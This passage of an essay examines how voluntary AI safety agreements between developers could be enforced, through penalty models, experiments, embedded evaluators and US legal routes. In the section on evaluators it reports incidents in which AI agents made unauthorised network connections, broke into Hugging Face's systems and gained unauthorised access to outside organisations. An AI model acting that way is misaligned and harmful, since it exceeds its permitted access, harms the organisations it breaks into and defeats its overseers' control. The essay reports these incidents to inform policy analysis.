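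With the large prize, Alpha can expect 5p + 2(1 − p) from racing, or 2 + 3p. Alpha would do at least as well by holding back only if p were at least 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. So Alpha would gain by breaking the agreement even if it were certain that Beta would keep it.

Suppose someone detects racing with probability q and then imposes a fine of s, whatever the other developer has done. The expected fine for racing is then qs. With the small prize, holding back is worthwhile if p is at least (2 − qs)/3, and with the large prize, it is worthwhile if qs is at least 2 − p.

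| Expected penalty (qs) | Small prize: Alpha holds back if | Large prize: Alpha holds back if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p is at least 2/3 | Never |
| 1 | p is at least 1/3 | Beta is certain to hold back |
| 1.5 | p is at least 1/6 | p is at least 1/2 |
| More than 2 | Always | Always |

A penalty can therefore be useful even if it is too small to deter racing by itself. With the large prize, Alpha races when the expected penalty is below 1, even if it trusts Beta to hold back. Between 1 and 2, Alpha holds back if it trusts Beta to do the same. Above 2, it holds back even if it expects Beta to cheat.

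The same expected penalty can come from frequent detection or from heavy fines. An expected penalty of 1.5 could be a one-in-four chance of paying 6. But if the chance of detection is only one in ten, the fine must exceed 20, four times the large prize, for holding back to be the better choice whether or not a developer trusts the others. A developer may be unable to pay that much, and a government may be unwilling to demand it from a company it depends on, so better detection is often more realistic.

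Detection also has to be accurate. If a developer that holds back has probability f of being wrongly accused, its expected penalty is fs. Only the difference between the expected penalties for racing and for holding back, (q − f)s, discourages racing. If inspectors accused half of the developers that raced and half of those that held back, this difference would be zero and the penalty would not discourage racing.

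The calculation changes if a lead in AI could make the winner overwhelmingly powerful. Suppose that racing alone is worth 50. Holding back is then worthwhile only if qs is at least 2 + 44p, so Alpha needs a bigger penalty the more it trusts Beta, because a trustworthy rival is easier to beat. An expected penalty of 10 would deter Alpha only if it thought Beta was probably racing already. In this situation, a compact that relied on trust would be most fragile when it seemed to be working.

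A sense of obligation can partly replace a penalty. If breaking Alpha's promise would trouble its managers as much as losing half a point, the fine can be half a point smaller and deter them equally well. Many students in Vanberg's experiment gave up 4 euros to keep a promise, which suggests that this effect is real, at least for small stakes.

The game includes only the developers. If both race, each still gets 2, but outsiders may face a much greater danger than if both had held back. So when racing has the higher payoff, we can expect a self-interested developer to race, but we can't conclude that racing is permissible.

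### Experiments on agreements and penalties

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested agreements with and without penalties in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). In each round, each member of a group of eight divided a set of tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. Like a fishing ground, the resource paid well until the group used it too heavily. Everyone gained if the whole group held back, but each person gained by taking more than the others.

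Groups that could neither talk nor punish earned about 21 percent of what the resource could have given them. A single chance to talk raised this to about 55 percent, and repeated chances to about 73 percent, though nobody could enforce what the group had agreed. Groups that could not talk, but whose members could pay a fee to fine each other, earned about 37 percent before fees and fines and only 9 percent after. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best. They earned about 93 percent, and 90 percent after fees and fines, because they rarely needed to fine anyone.

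In these results, agreements were quite useful even without penalties. Penalties did more harm than good when people had not agreed on a rule. They had no shared idea of what deserved a fine, and some seem to have used fines out of anger. A compact may therefore be worth having even if governments later add penalties, because it would establish what the penalties are for.

The laboratory conditions favored agreements, though, because the players saw the results after every round and had many rounds in which to respond. An AI developer might break an agreement once, in secret, and gain a lead that no later fine could take away.

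Penalties can also weaken people's sense of obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late arrivals eventually almost doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently the parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting until the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy.

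A small fine for breaking an AI compact might have the same effect, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could treat a $1 million fine as the price of skipping a test. The risk is smaller if the company cannot treat the penalty as a price, as with a public finding that it broke its word.

### A model of voluntary commitments in an AI race

If penalties help, the question is whether they should apply to every careless developer or only to those that have promised to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines this with a mathematical model.

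Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work. Working safely costs 1 per round, while working unsafely costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. In each round they share an income of 4 according to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins 10,000, and they split it if they tie. But with probability r, an unsafe winner suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

The prize is so large that the smaller sums hardly matter. If both developers work unsafely, they earn the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − r. They would therefore do better by both working safely if 1.5 × (1 − r) is less than 1, that is, if r is more than a third.

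Self-interest favours safety only when the risk of disaster from unsafe work, r, is much higher than the level at which both developers would gain from safety. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to work safely or unsafely. If it works safely, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it works unsafely, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Before accounting for disaster, unsafe work therefore yields 4.5 times as much, so safe work is the better choice only if r is above about 78 percent. When r is between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would be better off if both worked safely, but they tend to work unsafely.

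Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safe work before they start. A commitment takes effect only if both make it. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | How it works | Punishes cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful signer | Yes | Safely if the rival commits too, otherwise unsafely | No |
| Punishing signer | Yes | Safely if the rival commits too, otherwise unsafely | Yes |
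| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafely | No |
| Open racer | No | Always unsafely | No |
| Independent | No | Always safely | No |

A punishing signer slows down a rival that has broken its commitment, but also loses some speed itself. In a model of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever does best, those that raced openly dominated when the risk was low. Punishing signers dominated in the lower part of the range of risk where two developers would both benefit if both worked safely, but neither would benefit from doing so alone. At higher risks, most developers worked safely without committing.

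Cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, and became rarer when it slowed the punisher less than a third as much. The results were similar when an outside institution, rather than the cheats' rivals, did the punishing.

Developers in the model have a reason to commit even though nobody forces them to. Both kinds of signer work unsafely against a rival that refuses to sign, so a developer that refuses gives up its rival's restraint. The commitment resembles the promise "I will pause if you do", with a penalty for breaking it.

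The study also tested punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had made a commitment. When punishment took few resources and was effective, it discouraged unsafe work even when the risk was low and both developers would have gained from working unsafely. This is over-regulation in the study's terms, and the main reason it gives for recommending voluntary commitments is that developers who race openly, without promising safety, are not punished.

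That recommendation depends on whose losses count. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings and harms nobody else. Unsafe development at a 30 percent risk is therefore the best outcome for everyone in the model, because it includes only the developers in the race. If the disaster were an epidemic, hardly anyone would accept a 30 percent chance of it so that two companies could finish sooner.

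The model also assumes that developers owe only what they have promised. A developer that refuses to commit and then works unsafely counts as "honest" and goes unpunished. This is unfair to the people the developer endangers, because it owes them reasonable care even if it has signed nothing. The model is better suited to the parts of a compact that go beyond reasonable care, such as sharing research or waiting another 50 days after the checks are complete. For those parts, it gives some support to penalising only the companies that promised.

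### Evaluators inside the company

Fines and retaliation between rivals work only if someone notices a breach, and outsiders usually see a model only when the company releases it. A developer could break an agreement about training or internal use months before the release. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to solve this problem.

Anthropic announced its first team of outside evaluators on 15 October 2026, about a month after Amodei promised one. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes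 about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with outside evaluators, with some reservations, to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish, though not all of them get the last two in full.

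| Level of access | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, apart from redactions they can dispute publicly | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee on a risk team can see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

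Other developers have moved more slowly. OpenAI had promised the same step but had not presented a plan when Anthropic made its announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The White House accord does not require that outside auditors have the right to publish anything.

In the game, embedded evaluators raise q, the chance of detection. An evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers would probably hear about a large secret training run. But q is unlikely to come close to 1, because even employees miss things. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.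 After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The evaluators have less influence over s, the penalty for being caught. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can publish a critical report, but any penalty then depends on how customers, employees, investors and legislators react. Their reaction could be a substantial penalty for a company that recruits people on its reputation for safety, as Anthropic does, but would matter less to a company whose customers care mostly about price.

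Independence is another weak point. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware, so it lacks an auditor's financial interest in keeping a client. But Anthropic chose METR, and a company can choose a different reviewer next time. According to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and to let evaluators publish promptly.

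Evaluators at one company cannot show what another is doing. METR's presence at Anthropic may convince Google that Anthropic is keeping an agreement, but Anthropic learns nothing about Google. If the prize for winning the race is small, this could still help, because Google would have less reason to race out of fear. If the prize is large and there is no penalty for breaking the agreement, Google would race anyway, and would be more confident that Anthropic was not racing.

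An agreement on pacing would therefore need evaluators at every company that matters, and probably the same evaluators or at least the same rules. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, so a common evaluator is conceivable, but it would also alarm the companies, because people who move between rivals could carry secrets. Anthropic gives this risk as its reason for withholding its models' architecture. The six evaluators are not allowed to share what they see even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

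Rivals with far less in common than AI developers have managed to inspect each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Those inspectors could count missiles, but much of what matters about an AI model is invisible to someone standing next to the computers.

Evaluators also need something definite to check. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a reviewer who grades a vague commitment has to rely heavily on interpretation, and it may work better to turn each commitment into specific controls first. An evaluator could quickly establish whether a developer waited 60 days, but whether its controls were "robust" is a matter of opinion. The Paris Call has the same weakness, since its signatories promise outside testing but have no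 shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

### A motive, assurance and one excuse fewer

Enforcement affects a developer in several ways that are easy to confuse. One is that it gives the developer a motive to keep the agreement. Suppose Alpha is racing for the small prize and thinks there is an even chance that Beta will hold back. Without a penalty, Alpha does better by racing. An expected penalty of 1 for Alpha makes holding back the better choice, even if Beta faces no penalty.

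Enforcement also provides assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the others will do their part. If only Beta faces the penalty, Alpha's payoffs do not change, but Alpha now has reason to think that Beta will hold back. If that raises p from 1/2 to 3/4, Alpha will hold back as well. A fine on both developers therefore influences each of them through the penalty it would face itself and through its expectation that the other will comply. So a company that fully intends to keep an agreement might still want penalties in it, because they give it reason to expect that the others will keep it too.

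Alpha may also trust Beta because they have kept agreements before, because evaluators at Beta publish their findings, or because Beta would lose customers by cheating. With the small prize, anything that raises p above 2/3 is enough, even if no one can impose a fine, but with the large prize, assurance achieves nothing without a penalty.

Finally, enforcement takes away the excuse that others would cheat. Suppose Alpha starts using its model on day 20 and says that Beta would surely have done the same. If nobody outside Beta can check what Beta is doing, the public cannot tell whether this is a reasonable fear or a pretext. If evaluators at Beta report that it is still waiting, Alpha needs another justification.

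Some developers already rely on this excuse when they make their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do. It is hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the companies themselves, to tell whether those fears are justified. Inspections could also confirm the fears. If evaluators found that Beta had been cheating since day 5, Alpha would have proof instead of suspicion, and a much stronger case for ending the agreement.

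Alpha's fear that Beta would cheat could at most excuse Alpha from the part of the wait that only the agreement required. Alpha would still have to check its own model for dangerous faults, because Beta's cheating does not make Alpha's model any safer.

Enforcement can change what a developer has to do by meeting a condition in the agreement. Suppose Alpha promised to pause if it had good reason to believe Beta would pause too. Reliable inspections at Beta can give Alpha that reason, and Alpha then has a duty to pause that it did not have before. A penalty that only gives Alpha a motive to pause does not change its duties.

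### Whether an unenforced agreement creates any obligation

Some people would go further and say that there is no obligation without enforcement. The nineteenth-century English legal philosopher John Austin held something like this about law. He thought that having a legal duty meant being liable to punishment for disobeying a command. Applied to voluntary agreements, his view would mean that the companies took on no obligation when they signed the White House accord, and will have one only if somebody becomes able to punish them.

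H. L. A. Hart criticised Austin's view in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman orders a bank clerk to hand over money, the clerk is obliged to do so, in the sense that refusing would be foolish, but nobody would say that the clerk has an obligation to do so. A threat is therefore not enough to create an obligation. Hart argued that a threat is not necessary either, because a man who is certain to escape punishment, perhaps because he has bribed the police, may still have an obligation.

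Suppose METR's six evaluators all take the same week off in December, and the chance of detecting a breach falls to zero until they return. If obligations depended on enforcement, Anthropic's would lapse for that week and then resume. It makes more sense to say that Anthropic had the same obligations throughout, even though nobody was checking that week.

Penalties would also be hard to justify if they came before the obligation. When a government fines a company for breaking a promise, it treats the company as having done something wrong. If the company had no obligation until the fine existed, the fine would be more like a tax on a permitted activity. The parents at the day-care centres seem to have understood their fine that way. A company that treated fines for skipping safety tests as a business expense would be making the same mistake, and the public would be right to object even after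 the company had paid.

The evidence is mixed on the more cautious sceptical view that unenforced obligations exist but make no difference to what companies do. In the experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, agreements that nobody could enforce more than doubled what groups earned. Responsible Care apparently had no comparable effect. AI companies have kept some of their unenforced commitments, though often the ones that suited them. Even if companies ignored every unenforced promise, they would be unreliable because they had failed to do what they were supposed to do.

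The sceptic's argument is most persuasive when it appeals to fairness. A developer that holds back alone gets 0 in the game, while its rival wins the prize. It seems wrong to demand that one company ruin itself so that a less scrupulous one can win, and perhaps an agreement should be read as requiring this only if it says so. Rawls wanted penalties even among fair-minded people for a similar reason.

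This argument is plausible for a joint pause, because a single large cheat can defeat the pause's purpose. But it shows only that some obligations depend on assurance that others will comply, and a developer can have that assurance without penalties. It also has little bearing on most of what companies have promised. Hiring an auditor, for example, does not ruin a company whose rivals have none. If Meta has no outside auditor by 31 December, it may face no fine, but Google and the public will be able to say that it broke its word, and the fact that nobody could punish Meta would not excuse it.

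## How law can make a voluntary commitment enforceable

The White House accord has no penalties of its own, but breaking it may still have legal consequences, because general laws on contracts, injuries, advertising or investment can apply even to a promise described as voluntary. The main legal ways to enforce such a promise in the United States differ in who can use them and in whether the company already had the duty being enforced.

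| Route | What the claimant must show | Who can sue | New or old duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties exchanged definite promises, and one of them broke its promise | The parties, and outsiders only if the parties meant them to have that right | New |
| Reliance on a promise | Someone reasonably acted on the promise and would suffer an injustice if it failed | Whoever relied on it | New |
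| Careless protection | Someone took on a protective task and did it carelessly, and physical harm followed | The injured person | New for a helper who had no duty to help |
| Consumer law | A pledge was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Old duty not to deceive, applied to a new pledge |
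| Securities law | A company misled investors about something important | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Old duty not to mislead |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer broke its own published framework | California's attorney general | New legal duty with terms the developer wrote |

### Suing over the agreement itself

In American courts, an agreement can be a contract even if the parties never thought about the law, as when two people agree on the sale of a car. But according to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the American Law Institute's summary of the rules courts apply, parties can prevent a contract by making clear that they don't want one. Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" would help a company argue that the accord is not a contract.

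The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. A court would struggle to decide whether a company's controls were "robust", but could easily decide whether the company had hired an auditor by the end of the year.

The promiser must usually also have received something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. In *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891), an uncle had promised his nephew $5,000 if he gave up drinking, smoking, swearing and gambling until he turned 21. The nephew did so, and New York's highest court held that his restraint was consideration because he had been free to do these things.

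Doing what one already has a legal duty to do is traditionally not consideration. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen hired for a season in Alaska stopped work after arriving and demanded much higher pay. The company agreed to pay it because it could not find replacements in time. A federal court refused to enforce the company's promise because the men had offered only the work they already owed.

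Suppose Beta promises to share its safety research with Alpha, and Alpha promises in return to take reasonable care with its own models. Alpha already owed that care, so a court might not make Beta share the research. If Alpha instead promises to wait 60 days before using its model, when the necessary checks take ten, the other 50 days are consideration, because Alpha was free to start using the model on day 11.

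The rule has an exception for duties whose content the parties dispute in good faith. If Alpha and Beta disagree about how much testing the law requires and settle on a figure, each gives the other something by dropping its own view. Courts are therefore more likely to enforce an agreement that specifies a vague duty than one that repeats a clear duty. A promise to do what one already owes can still give the promisee a moral claim, but a court will usually not enforce it as a contract.

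The public might be unable to enforce even a valid contract among developers. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a company had contracted with a city to supply water to its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down after the company failed to provide enough water, and the owner sued. The same New York court rejected the claim because the company had not agreed to be liable to individual residents for fire damage. The accord's opening words about the future of the American people probably don't give individual Americans a right to sue either.

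The companies could sue one another more easily, but Google would find it hard to prove how much money Meta's lack of an auditor had cost it. Developers who wanted an enforceable contract could agree in advance on a reasonable sum to be paid for each missed audit and name an organisation entitled to claim it for the public.

Even without consideration, a court can sometimes enforce a promise because someone relied on it, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The promisor must have had reason to expect the reliance, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. Suppose a developer promises an evaluator a year of access, and the evaluator hires six people and turns down other work. If the developer then withdraws access, a court might award the evaluator its wasted costs. Most members of the public could not make such a claim, because they did nothing differently after the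 agreement. Reasonable reliance on a policy would also be hard to claim if its publisher had said the policy might change.

### Carelessly doing a protective task

A company that has no duty to protect people from someone else's model can acquire that duty by taking on the job of protecting them. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out. The Supreme Court said the Coast Guard did not have to operate a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working.

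Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) applies this idea to services that one party performs for another in order to protect third parties. If the first party is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the first party can be liable when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Its carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- It had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the injured person.
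- The harm happened because the other party or the injured person relied on it.

Suppose a laboratory called Gamma runs the shared emergency line for stolen models, and the other laboratories close their own warning systems because they trust it. One night nobody at Gamma answers, and thieves use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's equipment. Injured patients could argue that Gamma's line made them less safe than if it had never existed. Gamma had no duty to offer the line, so its duty to run it carefully is new.

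Outside auditors could be liable in a similar way if a developer relied on a careless audit. An industry standards body could also be liable. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court held that an association whose standards most blood banks followed owed a duty of care to patients. A man had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the association was advising against a screening test that might have detected infected donations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic should consider this case if they set up their planned standards authority.

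This route is much weaker against a company that does nothing to keep its promise. Courts disagree about whether a bare promise is an undertaking, and many require that the promiser started the task or that someone relied on the promise. A company that promises an audit but never hires an auditor may therefore be safer under section 324A than an auditor who does a poor job. Section 324A also covers only physical harm to people or property, so it would not cover purely financial losses, such as money a model transferred out of someone's bank account.

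Ordinary negligence law still requires developers to take reasonable care over their own models, whether or not they sign the accord. The accord could influence that law even for companies that did not sign. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that courts might come to treat the accord's controls as an industry standard and apply it to a new laboratory. The institute notes that this would have to be settled in court, which could take a long time.

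### A broken pledge as a deceptive practice

Consumer law probably offers the best chance of enforcing the accord itself. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under FTC policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that customers gave anything in exchange for the promise.

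Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* made this argument before the accord, about the 2023 White House commitments. It pointed out that executives had affirmed those commitments in public and that several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC also considers the overall impression a statement leaves, so cautious small print may not protect a company.

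The text of the 2026 accord similarly mentions building trust with customers, and Zuckerberg wrote in a post reproduced by The Western Journal that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. A business choosing an AI model for its payroll could easily take that as a reason to choose Meta's. If Meta never had its controls checked, the FTC could say that Meta had won customers with a false assurance.

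Meta could reply that the accord uses the words "believe" and "should", doesn't define the controls and sets no date. It could also say that it sincerely planned to hire an auditor and later changed its mind, but that reply would be weaker if it kept advertising the audit afterward. The companies agreed on deadlines in December, which provides the missing dates and helps the FTC if the companies also presented those deadlines to customers as promises.

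The FTC's remedies are also limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, now Meta, settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated the resulting order. An order that required yearly audits could turn the accord's vague undertaking into a much stricter duty.

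The Cato Institute supports this kind of enforcement but complains that the accord leaves the limits of enforcement unclear. The accord does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or which sanctions the government may use. Vague terms make it easier for a company to deny a breach and for an administration that dislikes the company to allege one.

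The company already had a duty not to deceive customers, and the pledge only gives it another way to breach that duty. A developer that never promised an audit doesn't violate section 5 by not having one, unless its silence misleads people. A developer that openly withdraws its promise before customers rely on it may also avoid liability. Consumer law therefore does more to make developers describe their safety measures honestly than to make them carry those measures out.

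### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, it took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The investigation covers unfair and deceptive practices and will probably look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was at the White House when the executives signed the accord.

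About two weeks after news of the investigation broke, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. The demands cover documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that they cover some marketing materials and that the agency plans to question top executives. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and neither report says the inquiry covers compliance with the accord.

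A case about broken pledges may be politically easier to bring than one about dangerous models. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false statements about them. Failing to carry out a pledged audit fits the false-statement category. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force, with Ferguson as a vice chair, is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

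Most states can act without the FTC because they have similar laws of their own. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before Engadget reported the federal demands.

### What companies tell investors

A company that describes its safety practices to investors takes on a further legal risk. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, that they relied on the misleading statement when buying or selling, and that they lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring a case, and doesn't have to prove that investors relied on the statement or lost money.

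Courts treat a company's factual claims differently from its statements of ideals. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left after breaking its ethics code, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by publicising the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code mostly expresses what a company hopes for. After an explosion in a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, investors claimed that the company had misrepresented its safety record. A court let that case proceed, though, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million.

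The statement "An outside auditor examined our controls this year" is closer to Massey's claims because it is either true or false, while "We believe in robust controls" is closer to Hewlett-Packard's code.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can also sue over false statements in the registration documents without proving that the company knew they were false. If Anthropic's documents misdescribed its safety commitments, the claims could be very large. But the money would go to shareholders, so people injured by a model would get nothing unless they owned shares.

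### Statutes that turn a published policy into a duty

California's SB 53 is more direct, requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. Because the developer must comply with its own framework, it can be fined for breaking it even if it deceived nobody and nobody was hurt. Only the attorney general can bring the case.

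The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A voluntary agreement can become enforceable through this requirement. If the six companies agree on a minimum standard for testing in January and Google writes it into its framework, Google has a legal duty in California to follow it, even if the agreement itself never becomes a contract.

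The developer keeps a lot of control over what its framework says. It may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic's rewrite of its pausing policy would probably have satisfied this rule, since the company published the new text and an explanation. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, the attorney general can at most hold the company to that wording. SB 53 makes it riskier to ignore a written commitment, so it may also encourage companies to write weaker ones.

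The statute requires a developer to have a framework, but the developer writes many of the terms, so the framework is partly a promise and partly law. Similarly, in the European Union, a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties. A company that does not sign or follow the code still has those duties, but it must show that it complies by other adequate means, which is less convenient.

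### When a public statement binds a state

International law has a rule that would suit unilateral safety pledges well if it applied to companies. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not appear. But in 1974 its president and ministers publicly announced several times that France would stop atmospheric testing after that year's round.

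In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A state's declaration creates an obligation if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound. Nobody has to accept the declaration or give anything in return. The court based this on good faith, reasoning that other states may trust such a declaration and are entitled to insist that the state honor it.

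The court then decided, by nine votes to six, that the dispute had disappeared because France was now bound to stop the tests, as Australia and New Zealand wanted. It therefore never ruled on whether the tests had been illegal. France was legally obliged to stop whether or not it already had a duty to do so, which makes the case a clear example of a new obligation created by words alone.

One of the dissenting judges, Federico de Castro, saw little sign that France had meant to take on a legal obligation rather than announce a policy. The court later became more cautious too. In 1986, an ICJ chamber ruled on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a commission's decision even if it put the border through Mali's capital. The chamber held that this remark did not bind Mali. The two countries could have made an ordinary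 agreement if they had wanted to be bound, whereas France had no such simple way to reassure the whole world.

The rule that public declarations can be legally binding covers states because they have no legislature or ordinary court above them, and such declarations are one of the few ways they can commit themselves. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. Companies are subject to national laws that already determine which promises courts will enforce, and American contract law deliberately excludes many promises made without getting anything in return. If every public statement by a company were legally binding, an executive could create a legal obligation to everyone in the world by answering a reporter's question carelessly.

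A government could bind itself by making a public declaration. If the French president publicly declared that France would allow no AI training run above a certain size, and clearly intended other states to rely on this, the declaration might bind France. It would not bind the companies named in the Paris Call unless France then passed a law.

### When the law forbids the agreement

Some agreements are illegal as well as unenforceable. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain competition. The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases. States and private parties can also sue, and private parties who win normally receive three times what they lost.

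An agreement can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act without being a valid contract. An informal understanding reached over dinner is enough if the companies actually agreed. A court could therefore punish developers for a compact that is too vague to enforce. The more firmly developers assure the public that they are acting together, the more evidence they give someone who wants to sue them for it.

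Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices, and judge most others by the "rule of reason". Under this rule, the claimant first shows that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, and the claimant can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits.

Under this test, safety alone does not justify restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from discussing fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, shoddy work that put lives at risk. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry could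 not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was not good for the public in its own line of business.

A pact to wait 60 days before using a new model would face the same problem if the companies defended it by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. Courts applying the test look at effects on competition, while the main purpose of such a pact is to protect outsiders who buy nothing from the companies. That seems to be a gap in the law, but courts have reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow down a technology can hurt the public as well as protect it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

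Shared standards carry less antitrust risk than a shared slowdown because they can help customers compare products. But companies can also abuse them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as lobbying protected from antitrust liability. The accord's promise to meet regularly on standards is not automatically illegal, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that it may raise antitrust concerns.

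### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, listed in the accord as xAI), filing *Buist v. Anthropic* in California on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' friendly replies as the acceptance. It also reports that the complaint cites no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

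Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake.

The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to do something together. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, for example, does not slow any product by a definite amount. The plaintiffs must also show that their subscriptions lost value, which may be difficult when models are still improving quickly. But a signed pact with a waiting period or capability limit would remove much of the doubt about whether there was an agreement.

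### Whether a pause needs a waiver

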